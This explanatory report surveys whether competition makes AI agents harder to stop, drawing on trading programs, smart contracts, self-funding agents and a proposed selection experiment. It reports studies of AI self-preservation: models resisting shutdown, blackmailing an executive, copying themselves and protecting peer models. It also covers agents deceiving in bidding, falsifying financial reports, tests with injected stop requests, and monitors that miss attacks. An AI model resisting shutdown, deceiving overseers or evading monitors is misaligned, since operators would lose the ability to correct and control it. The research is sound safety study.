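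Under Carey and Everitt's definition, a contract with no off switch is not obedient, because a request to stop has no effect. But it doesn't act against the request either. Its developers chose to make it impossible to stop, and its code never detects or reacts to an attempt.

The people who run the network can still intervene if enough of them agree. After an attacker drained an investment fund called the DAO in 2016, most of them adopted new software that moved the money back. Reaching that agreement took weeks, so this kind of intervention is no substitute for a kill switch. Some private blockchains, such as Hyperledger Fabric, give administrators control over contracts.

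### Why users may not want a stop key

Users may prefer a contract that nobody can stop, because whoever holds the key could rob them. A government or a blackmailer could also pressure that person. Without a key, users have to trust only the code, which they can have inspected before they deposit any money. In a related argument, trent (2020) says that letting anyone use Ethereum without permission has drawbacks but is what makes the network so dynamic.

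But the code may be faulty. Seneviratne cites a study that counted as many as 23,327 vulnerable contracts on Ethereum. A stop key could limit the damage from a bug, but Seneviratne warns that attackers could target it and users may fear its misuse.

Whether an upgrade key makes users safer depends on how likely a bug is and how likely the key is to be stolen. Suppose a contract holds $100 million and has a 2% chance each year of a bug that would cost users everything. If developers with the key can save half the money on average, the key saves users an expected $1 million a year. But if there is also a 1.5% chance each year that a thief gets the key and takes everything, the expected loss from theft is $1.5 million a year, and users would be better off without the key.

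The developers could instead require three out of five people to approve any change. If this reduces the chance of theft to 0.1%, the expected cost falls to $100,000 a year. Collecting approvals takes time, so they might save only 30% of the money after a bug. That still saves an expected $600,000 a year, which is more than the expected cost of theft, so the key is now worth having. A key that can only pause the contract is safer still, because a thief could freeze the money but not take it.

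If users move their money to contracts without keys, the market is selecting for code that nobody can stop. In stock trading, by contrast, a firm gains nothing from being unable to stop its own program. To confirm that this selection happens, a study would have to compare deposits in otherwise similar contracts with and without keys. Even if the study confirmed it, the trait would be one that developers chose to protect users rather than a defense that the program developed for itself.

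### The EU's rule on interrupting smart contracts

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires an off switch for one narrow group of smart contracts, those that carry out agreements to share data. The Act has applied since September 12, 2025, according to the European Commission. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the vendor must include functions that can stop or interrupt the contract, strictly control access to it, and make it possible to archive its records after it ends.

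Article 36 doesn't cover trading bots and automated exchanges unless they carry out a data-sharing agreement. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX GmbH, also exempts contracts that a company develops solely for its own internal use. Under the preamble, interrupting a contract implies the consent of both parties. Article 36 therefore doesn't give regulators their own kill switch, although Seneviratne says it empowers authorities to intervene.

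In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package to simplify digital law. It argued that several of the article's key terms were unclear and that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can change. Frankfurt School (2026) also supported deletion, calling the provision impracticable. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) recommended keeping the article because automated data sharing would otherwise lose important minimum safeguards.

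The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, seemed to favor deletion. A June draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), repeated the Commission's reasons for it. On October 21, the member states agreed on a position covering the whole package, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and that negotiations can start only after that. Article 36 remains in force for now.

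### Agents that pay for their own computing

An operator can normally stop a bot by not paying for its server. That wouldn't work on an agent that earned its own money and paid its own bills. In February 2026, Sigil Wen promoted an experiment of this kind called Automaton. COAI Research's *Position* quotes the project's slogan: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to TBPN Digest (2026), the agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and can rent computers, launch apps and pay for its use of a language model without a person approving each step. It can also edit its own code. According to the crypto publication Bankless, the agent monitors its balance and "dies" if it doesn't earn enough to keep running.

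The project's description, repeated with a copy of its code on GitHub's *Automaton* page, calls it the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate and evolve without a human. Bankless points out that the payment system and the wallets already existed, and that the project's contribution was to combine them under the earn-or-die rule. The code shows what the developers designed the agent to do, but not whether it can earn enough to keep running, and there seems to be no public record of an Automaton that has covered its costs for long.

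Even a long-running agent might be losing money. If its owner gives it $90 and it costs $2 a day to run, it lasts 45 days with no income. If it earns $1.50 a day, it lasts 180 days without covering its costs. To show that an agent supports itself, the project would have to publish the agent's income and expenses, and separate payments by real customers from those by the owner and curious fans.

The claim that Automaton doesn't need humans is also doubtful. According to a post on crypto exchange OKX's website, the agent reaches its language model through a closed-source server owned by Conway, the business behind the project. If so, Conway can stop any agent that depends on this server by refusing its requests. The company that supplies the model could do the same. The agent's own wallet protects it if its operator stops paying, but not if either company refuses to serve it.

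*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, describes a more ambitious design in which an agent earns money online, pays its running costs, adapts its strategy and launches copies of itself on rented computers. A population of such agents would fit Lewontin's conditions for selection more closely than trading firms do. The copies would inherit the agent's code, changes to that code would make them differ, and their earnings would determine which ones kept running.

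Selection would then favor agents that earned more or spent less. A stopped agent earns nothing, so selection could also favor agents that avoided being stopped, for example by renting a second server. Suppliers would counter this pressure if they identified agents that ignored stop requests and cut them off.

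## Do AI agents resist being stopped, and does competition make it worse?

Cutting off agents that ignore stop requests matters only if some agents ignore them. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether agents do this since 2025, but nearly always on a single model with no rivals. In other experiments, language models competed for customers, contracts or scarce energy, but researchers measured lying and aggression and didn't try to stop the agents. So we know much more about whether agents resist being stopped than about whether competition makes them resist more.

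### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an independent lab, ran the best-known test. A model solves a list of math problems and uses a command to request each new one. Partway through, it receives a warning that its next request will trigger a script that shuts the model down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

In Palisade's first round of tests, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still resisted in 7 of 100. Models from Anthropic and Google complied almost every time.

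*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes a later version of the test with 13 models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports about 90% for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test.

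The high rates are hard to interpret because the models had a task to finish and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. A model that carries on may just be following its instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind checked this by telling three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown, which was to keep requesting problems, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace the models and that they would be wiped out. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that. But in Palisade's own test, models did resist more often after being told that they would never run again.

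### Models that learn of their replacement

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies an office job and access to fictional company emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Several models tried to blackmail the executive. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to take harmful actions of this kind.

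The researchers deliberately removed the less harmful options, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this with those options available. The results also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that additional training had cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19%, and that its recent models scored at or near zero. This is encouraging, but a good score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than a good score on a new one, because a model may recognize the well-known test. In the original experiment, Claude attempted blackmail much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning.

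Apollo Research, another testing organization, found lower rates for OpenAI's o1 in 2024. After finding messages about its replacement, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, but in less than 1% when it wasn't strongly instructed to pursue its goal.

Evidence from ordinary use is limited. Anthropic wrote in its summary that it knew of no real case like those in its experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, in which a system deceived the user, acted covertly or departed from what the user intended. These cases cover a much broader range of behavior than resisting being stopped.

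### Would a model recommend its own replacement?

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead of sabotage. Suppose a company's current model scores 80 on a set of benchmarks and a possible replacement scores 82. The researchers asked a model twice whether to switch, telling it once that it was the current system and once that it was the replacement. The figures were the same both times, so its advice should have been the same too. They defined the self-preservation rate as

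(scenarios where the model advises keeping the current system when it plays that system, but switching when it plays the replacement) ÷ (all scenarios).

A model that answered at random would score 25%, since it would have a one-in-two chance of each answer. It would show the opposite pattern, arguing against itself in both roles, just as often. The researchers found that pattern extremely rare, so chance can't explain the results.

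Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate at 3.5%. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.2 scored 61% and GPT-5.1 scored 20%. Models were most inconsistent when the replacement was only slightly better, which left more room to argue about the drawbacks of switching.

To test whether the models were arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned them, the researchers also had models judge the two systems as outsiders. Models in the replacement's role usually gave advice close to the outsiders', but the most inconsistent models did not when they were in the current system's role. Most of the distortion therefore came from the role that faced removal, although outsiders also often preferred the current system when the improvement was tiny.

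A model can score low without showing good judgment. When the researchers used real model names and benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to nearly every proposed replacement, including weaker models. The test also covers only what a model recommends, so a model that argues for keeping itself might still stop when told to.

### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect each other. In some scenarios, a model had to grade another model's work, and a failing grade meant the other model would be shut down. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted against their instructions in order to protect the other model. The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. Models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Dawn Song, who led the research,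 told *Fortune* that the prompts never mentioned protecting anyone.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated part of this work on five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size sometimes differed. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, possibly because Google had updated the model.

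The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the human about as often as they had protected another model. This looks more like leniency toward a colleague than loyalty to other AI systems, but it's still a problem for anyone who relies on one AI system to decide when to stop another.

### 63,000 requests to stop

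The largest and most recent test is closer to ordinary work. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond as if it were the agent. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten cutoff points per recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

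An agent has good reason to suspect a stop request, because an attacker could have sent it. The researchers therefore signed each request digitally and gave the agent a way to check the signature. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check. The researchers also counted it as non-compliant if it kept working.

Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work by typing commands. The rate was 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions. The next table gives the Terminal-Bench 2 results. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid an unauthorized stop request in a file or query result that the agent read, so the agent should not have stopped.

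| Model | Kept going, with a signature check available | Kept going, with no way to check | Stopped for a hidden, unauthorized request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
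| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the stop requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking. By contrast, almost anyone who could put text in front of Gemini 3.1 Pro could stop it. That would be a serious flaw in a trading firm's agent, because a rival could switch it off.

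Doubt doesn't explain every case, because some agents checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. The published percentages imply roughly 300 such cases, or 0.5% of all tests. Some may be harmless, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Other agents gave unfinished work as the reason. Kimi K3, for example, verified the request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a completed repair.

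Even at a rate of 0.5%, at least one agent in a large group is likely to carry on. If a firm tried to stop 200 agents at once and each had an independent 0.5% chance of carrying on, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%.

### How strong is the evidence for resistance?

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of dangerous AI behavior. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole behavior and would generalize to real use. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which in their scheme means that the evidence points toward it but has significant flaws, not that the behavior is unlikely. The most common flaw was that the studies were artificial, and none scored high on generalizing to real use.

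The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the work of Migliarini, Potter, Biyani and their colleagues. *ShutdownMod* answers part of the criticism by using real developers' sessions, which outside judges found harder to recognize as tests. But the models were still responding to recordings, usually of another model's work. The 2026 evidence makes it fairly clear that some current agents sometimes fail to stop when they should. It gives much less support to the idea that they do so to keep themselves running, since their stated reasons mostly concern the task or whether the request was authentic.

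### Training models to win customers

Research on competition has mostly measured honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for the same product and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. This training resembles selection because the more successful messages shape the next version of the model.

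The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after one form of this training, in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
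| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest increase, which El and Zou correctly report as 188.6%, started from a very low rate. They compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the change may come from further training of any kind. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would have isolated the effect of competition. The simulated customers also could not discover a false claim after the purchase, whereas a real seller would have to deal with returns and complaints.

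In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts, and each agent privately knew what it could deliver. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers conclude that competition pushes self-improving agents toward deception. When the rules allowed deception, one model made more false claims after the rewrite, and its share of contracts won rose from 12% to 56%.

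But even when their instructions didn't mention deception, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions before any rewriting. Each agent also rewrote its instructions only once. The researchers call deception evolutionarily stable, meaning that honest agents couldn't displace deceptive ones, but testing that would require many rounds in which both kinds competed and the losers disappeared.

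### Threatening agents with elimination

Other experiments tell an agent that poor results will end its participation. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models prepare a fictional company's financial reports and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported accurately in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, they reported false profits in 40% to 80% of runs. The researchers ran each model only five times. The threat was also present in every year, and a model might hide losses without one, so the experiment can't show how much the threat contributed.

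In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents chose memes to post and earned points when simulated users liked them. All ten models chose harmful memes more often when they were told they had to reach a target to stay in the game than when they were not. The average increase was about 15 percentage points, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The change appeared in the first round, before any agent had lost anything.

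Self-preservation can't fully explain this behavior. In another version of the experiment, three of the models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, and they recommended harmful memes even more often, by 9 points on average. The agents seem to have expected harmful memes to earn more.

They were often wrong about that. Six of the ten models had a lower return on investment under the threat than without it, and GPT-5.1 lost most of its return. In tournaments between agents, those that avoided harmful memes finished higher overall. If the researchers had removed the least successful agents and copied the rest, harmful choices might have become rarer. Telling agents that they are competing can therefore have the opposite effect from selecting them by their results.

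### Survival games

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they used energy with every step and died when it ran out. In one test, two agents had little energy left and nowhere to find more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never did. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials.

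In another test, researchers told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. But the agents that obeyed got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, presumably because they died on the way. An agent that refused may have worked out that it couldn't deliver the treasure anyway.

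The kind of competition also matters. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive. When all of them survived and competed only to reproduce, attacks disappeared. *The Energy Society* (2026) reviews earlier work in which survival pressure had opposite effects. In one study, it made agents in a debate so competitive that they did the task worse, while in another it led to more cooperative societies.

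No operator ordered any of these agents to stop. Attacking a rival for energy is closer to a trading program taking another firm's money than to a program that refuses to shut down.

### Traders that follow instructions

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes the most relevant simulation for trading. Language models were assigned roles such as value investor or market maker in a simulated stock market with a realistic order book. They followed these roles even when doing so lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that such agents don't try to maximize profit unless instructed to.

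An agent that follows its instructions even when they lose money might also accept a costly order to shut down, although Lopez-Lira didn't test this. But most firms would tell a trading agent to make a profit, which could conflict with an order to shut down. Palisade's results suggest that the agent may then treat the shutdown as an obstacle unless its instructions clearly give the shutdown priority.

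Agents that learn from rewards may be less obedient than agents that only follow a prompt. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes agents in a simple grid world that almost never accepted a shutdown when trained by standard methods. They accepted shutdowns reliably only after the researchers redesigned their goal. A firm that rewarded its trading agents for profit during training could face the same problem if each stop reduced that profit.

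### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary competition and measure whether agents stop when told to. The closest is a small part of Migliarini and colleagues' study. They added a sentence to the instructions for one family of models, saying that they would also ask a competitor and compare the answers. The self-preservation rate rose from 76.6% to 81.4% in the standard version and from 33.2% to 38.9% in the version that reasons at length. The reasoning version's results varied by about 15 points from run to run, so its increase may be due to chance. Mentioning a competitor is also a very weak form of competition.

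A better experiment would start with identical trading agents in a simulated market like Lopez-Lira's. Each agent would have a written strategy it could revise, and enough access to its own isolated computer that a version that resists being stopped could arise. After each round, the researchers would remove a fifth of the agents and replace them with slightly altered copies of the others. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses a similar rule: every ten turns, it removes the agent that has contributed least.

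The researchers would compare four groups.

| Group | Which agents they remove | What a stop costs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | The least profitable | Part of its profit |
| B | The least profitable | Nothing, because the researchers make up the loss |
| C | A random fifth | Part of its profit |
| D | A random fifth | Nothing |

All the agents would sometimes receive genuine stop requests while trading. At the end, the researchers would measure what share of agents ignored a signed request after verifying it. If rewriting the strategies makes agents less obedient, that share should rise in all four groups. If selection for profit makes agents ignore instructions in general, it should rise in both A and B. Selection for resistance itself would appear as an extra increase in A, equal to (A − B) − (C − D). If the rates in A, B, C and D were 9%, 4%, 3% and 3%, the extra increase would be 5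 percentage points.

The agents' instructions shouldn't mention elimination, because *MemeEconomy* found that agents change their behavior as soon as they are told about it. A fifth group could be warned about elimination without any selection, which would show how much the warning alone affects behavior.

The advantage of resisting might be small. Suppose an agent earns an average of $100 per session when it isn't stopped, researchers stop it in one session out of five, and each stop costs it $30. An agent that always complies would average $94 per session, while one that never complies would average $100. If profits have a standard deviation of $50 per session, the resistant agent would have earned more after 25 sessions about two-thirds of the time. Selection would favor it, but the experiment would have to run for many rounds.

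Detection could easily cancel this advantage. The agent would face about five stops in 25 sessions. If the researchers caught half of all violations and removed every agent they caught, a resistant agent would have a 97% chance of removal in each round. If they caught only 5%, the chance would be 23%. Running the experiment at several detection rates would show how closely operators have to monitor agents to cancel the advantage.

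The final measurement would need many tests because the rates are low. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 4%, researchers need about 1,100 independent tests in each group, and the four-way comparison needs more. Agents descended from the same ancestor aren't independent, so each group should consist of many separate populations. Researchers should also use tasks and stop requests that the agents haven't met during selection, because an agent might otherwise have learned only to recognize the test.

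## What does the trading record imply for AI agents?

Nobody has yet tested whether competition makes AI agents harder to stop, so people who expect this rely on an argument:

1. Competition rewards performance. Agents that do better receive more money, more work or more copies.
2. Being stopped lowers an agent's performance.
3. Some variants of an agent are harder to stop than others, and their copies inherit this.
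4. Nothing offsets the advantage of these variants.
5. Hard-to-stop agents therefore spread, even if nobody wants them to.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a broader argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions for selection to AI and argued that companies and armies under competitive pressure will hand more work to whichever systems give them an advantage. The most successful systems might be ones that deceive people and gain power. To counter this, Hendrycks proposed designing the systems' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

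Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents dangerous. These pressures include the choices of people who train, deploy and use agents, so a developer who keeps the better of two training runs is applying one. Hammond and colleagues also recommend learning from existing regulation of interacting systems in financial markets.

### What competition rewards

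Trading firms compete on performance, but Farmer estimates that it takes about four years to distinguish a good strategy from a lucky one. A critic could say that selection this slow can't shape AI agents, because developers replace their models every few months.

Selection can be much faster among AI agents than among trading firms, because it doesn't have to wait for bankruptcies. A company can run two agents on the same thousand tasks in an afternoon and give all its work to the better one the next day. Copying is also more exact, because a developer can duplicate an AI system perfectly. Hammond and colleagues expect millions of instances of a single system.

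Fast selection depends heavily on what the buyer measures. An afternoon's test will probably cover speed, price and the share of tasks completed. Such a test favors stoppable agents only if the buyer also sends stop requests and marks down agents that ignore them. So knowing that competition rewards performance isn't enough to predict whether agents will become easier or harder to stop.

### Which stops cost performance

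Stopping a program can also save money. If Knight Capital's staff had disconnected the router after five minutes, the firm would have lost about $51 million instead of $460 million. Over a long enough period, a firm that can stop its programs might outperform one that can't, which would make the argument's second premise false. But on most days no such accident happens, and others may bear much of the loss when one does, so a firm can still profit from removing a control that society would be better off keeping.

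Trading firms mostly cut the controls that constantly burdened them, such as brokers' checks on every order, and had less reason to give up off switches.

Human approval is the control that constantly slows AI agents down. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop, and that advantage could be large. An agent that takes 200 actions a day and waits three minutes for approval of each one spends ten hours waiting. A rival that takes as many actions but needs approval for only one in 20 waits half an hour.

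If companies behave as trading firms did, they will stop requiring human approval for agents' actions long before they remove the off switches. But the person who approves an agent's actions is also well placed to notice when the agent needs to be stopped. Without that person, the company still has an off switch but may learn too late that it needs to use it.

### Where hard-to-stop agents could come from

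In the documented trading cases, people made the programs harder to stop. Brokers skipped checks, Goldman's staff lifted automatic blocks, and blockchain developers built programs without keys to stop them. The programs could not interfere with their own off switches, so the market could not select for programs that did.

AI models differ in how often they continue after a stop request, so selection has some variation to act on. These rates are now low, and they fall further when the request is clear and the agent can verify it. But selection can make a rare trait common if the trait has a steady advantage.

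Suppose 0.5% of a company's agents ignore stop requests and earn $100 a session, while the rest comply and average $94, as in the earlier example. If the company allocates work in proportion to earnings, the ratio of resistant agents to compliant ones grows by about 6.4% each round. The resistant agents become the majority after 86 rounds, which takes about seven years if the company reallocates work monthly, or 20 months if weekly. The calculation assumes that copies of the agents behave exactly like the originals and that nobody intervenes.

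An agent can also become hard to stop without resisting anyone, because people depend on it. Disconnecting Knight's router would have interrupted its customers' trading. Shutting down an AI agent that runs a hospital's schedule or a bank's payments would similarly disrupt the people who use those services. Conitzer warns in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may be tempted to keep enjoying a system's benefits when they should shut it down. People rely more on agents that perform better, so competition can produce agents that are hard to stop even if every agent is obedient.

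### What could cancel the advantage

The trading record suggests that other forces can offset the advantage of hard-to-stop programs. Knight lost its independence because of its accident, some clearing brokers insisted on checks, and the SEC banned naked access. In the example with the $94 and $100 agents, the resistant agents' share stops growing if the company finds and removes only 6% of them each round.

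But the company can only remove the agents it finds. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Over ten trials, 20 of the 40 attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

This pattern is worse than an average detection rate suggests. Suppose 40 agents each use one of these methods, and each round a monitor catches half of the agents whose methods it detects only sometimes. In the first round, it catches 14 of the 40 agents. In the second, it catches three of the remaining 26, and 20 of the 23 survivors use methods it never detects. The detection rate has fallen from 35% to 12%, which could look like an improvement in the agents' behavior. Operators would need to keep changing their monitoring to avoid selecting for whatever it misses.

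Regulators also responded late to naked access, which was already widespread when the ban took effect. The delay was tolerable because brokers could still add the checks. A late response to hard-to-stop agents would be more dangerous, because correcting the mistake might require stopping them.

### Resistance without competition

An agent might also resist shutdown without having any rivals. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, because they couldn't pursue those goals after being shut down. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that many kinds of agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because some aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. This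 is called instrumental convergence.

A trading agent told to earn $1 million by Friday will fail if someone stops it on Wednesday. Older trading programs would have failed too, but they couldn't plan around an off switch. An agent that can plan might treat the switch as another obstacle to meeting its target.

Thorstad argues that this reasoning leaves out how an agent weighs its goals. An agent that wants to make a profit may also want to respect its owner's wishes. Staying on after a stop request would help with the first goal but violate the second, so we can't predict what the agent will do from its profit goal alone. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told to.

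A stop request also gives the agent information. Suppose an agent expects to earn $100 by continuing but sees a 1% chance of losing $1,000 instead. Continuing is worth 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $89. If a request to stop convinces the agent that the chance of the loss is 20%, continuing is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $1,000 = −$120. An agent that cares about the money will then prefer to stop. Thorstad concludes that people who expect agents to resist being stopped need to show that agents will be badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them.

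Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would set back most goals, so most agents would have a reason to stop. This argument is weaker for ordinary accidents, since one firm can lose $460 million without much effect on most other goals.

Researchers also disagree about how agents behave in situations they never met in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and showed that most of these goals can favor avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible, because an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. By the same reasoning, an agent that has learned to comply with stop requests should also comply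 in new situations. The market-making experiments give some reason to doubt this, since Yang and Xu found that caution learned against one adversary didn't protect a program equally well in every market.

Developers can also accidentally teach an agent to value staying on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge that had to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent had learned from human feedback that the top of the ladder was valuable, so it stayed there and never fetched the key. A firm that rewarded its trading agent for uptime, because uptime usually goes with profit, could make a similar mistake.

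One proposed remedy is to train agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments in which such agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to postpone their shutdown. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without favoring longer runs. But if a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an ordinary agent always postpones its shutdown and gets ten coins, while an indifferent agent postpones it half the time and averages 5.5.

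Researchers call this kind of loss a safety tax, and Thorstad doubts that it is always worth accepting. Competition can also select against agents that incur it, because a buyer who judges agents only by the coins they collect will choose the one that postpones its shutdown. Brokers whose checks delayed orders were at a similar disadvantage until the SEC required all brokers to run such checks.

### The off-switch game

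In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled when an agent would let a human switch it off. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. It wants what the human wants, but only the human knows for certain whether the action is good.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Agent's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
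|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. If U is the action's value, the agent gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by waiting, compared with the better of its other two options. This is never negative if the human always decides correctly. Here it is 6 − 0 = 6.

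The gain disappears if the agent is certain of the action's value. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. If it knows the action is worth −20, it can switch itself off without asking. The human can't tell it anything useful in either case, so it has no reason to keep the off switch working.

Human error makes waiting less attractive. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in the original example is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off as long as the human errs less than about 43% of the time. A more confident agent has less reason to wait. If it thinks the action is 95% likely to be good, acting immediately is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it prefers to wait only if the human errs less than about 10% of the time.

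Competition can have a similar effect by penalizing delay. With a perfect human, the confident agent gains 1 by waiting. If a faster rival would take part of the trade in the meantime, so that waiting also loses the agent 2, it does better to act immediately, even though its objective still matches the human's exactly. A firm could avoid this by letting its agent act while keeping a switch that works at any time, but the human would then have to stop a bad action after it had begun.

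The result also depends on the agent sharing the human's goal. Suppose an agent is certain that only profit matters, and it is considering a trade that will earn 10. If it expects its compliance department to block the trade 40% of the time for legal reasons, waiting is worth 6 to the agent and acting is worth 10, so it loses by deferring.

Even an agent with a fixed goal can benefit from asking about facts. Citigroup's algorithm had no way to detect that the trader had typed 58 million into the wrong field. An agent whose only goal was to carry out the trader's real intention might have asked about a $444 billion basket before selling any of it.

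### How trading programs differ from AI agents

Legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that AI agents break an old assumption of safety law, that only people might resist being stopped. A train resists braking only through its momentum, but a capable agent may understand the mechanism meant to stop it and work against it. None of the trading programs in the regulators' accounts could do this, so their record can't show how such agents would behave under competition.

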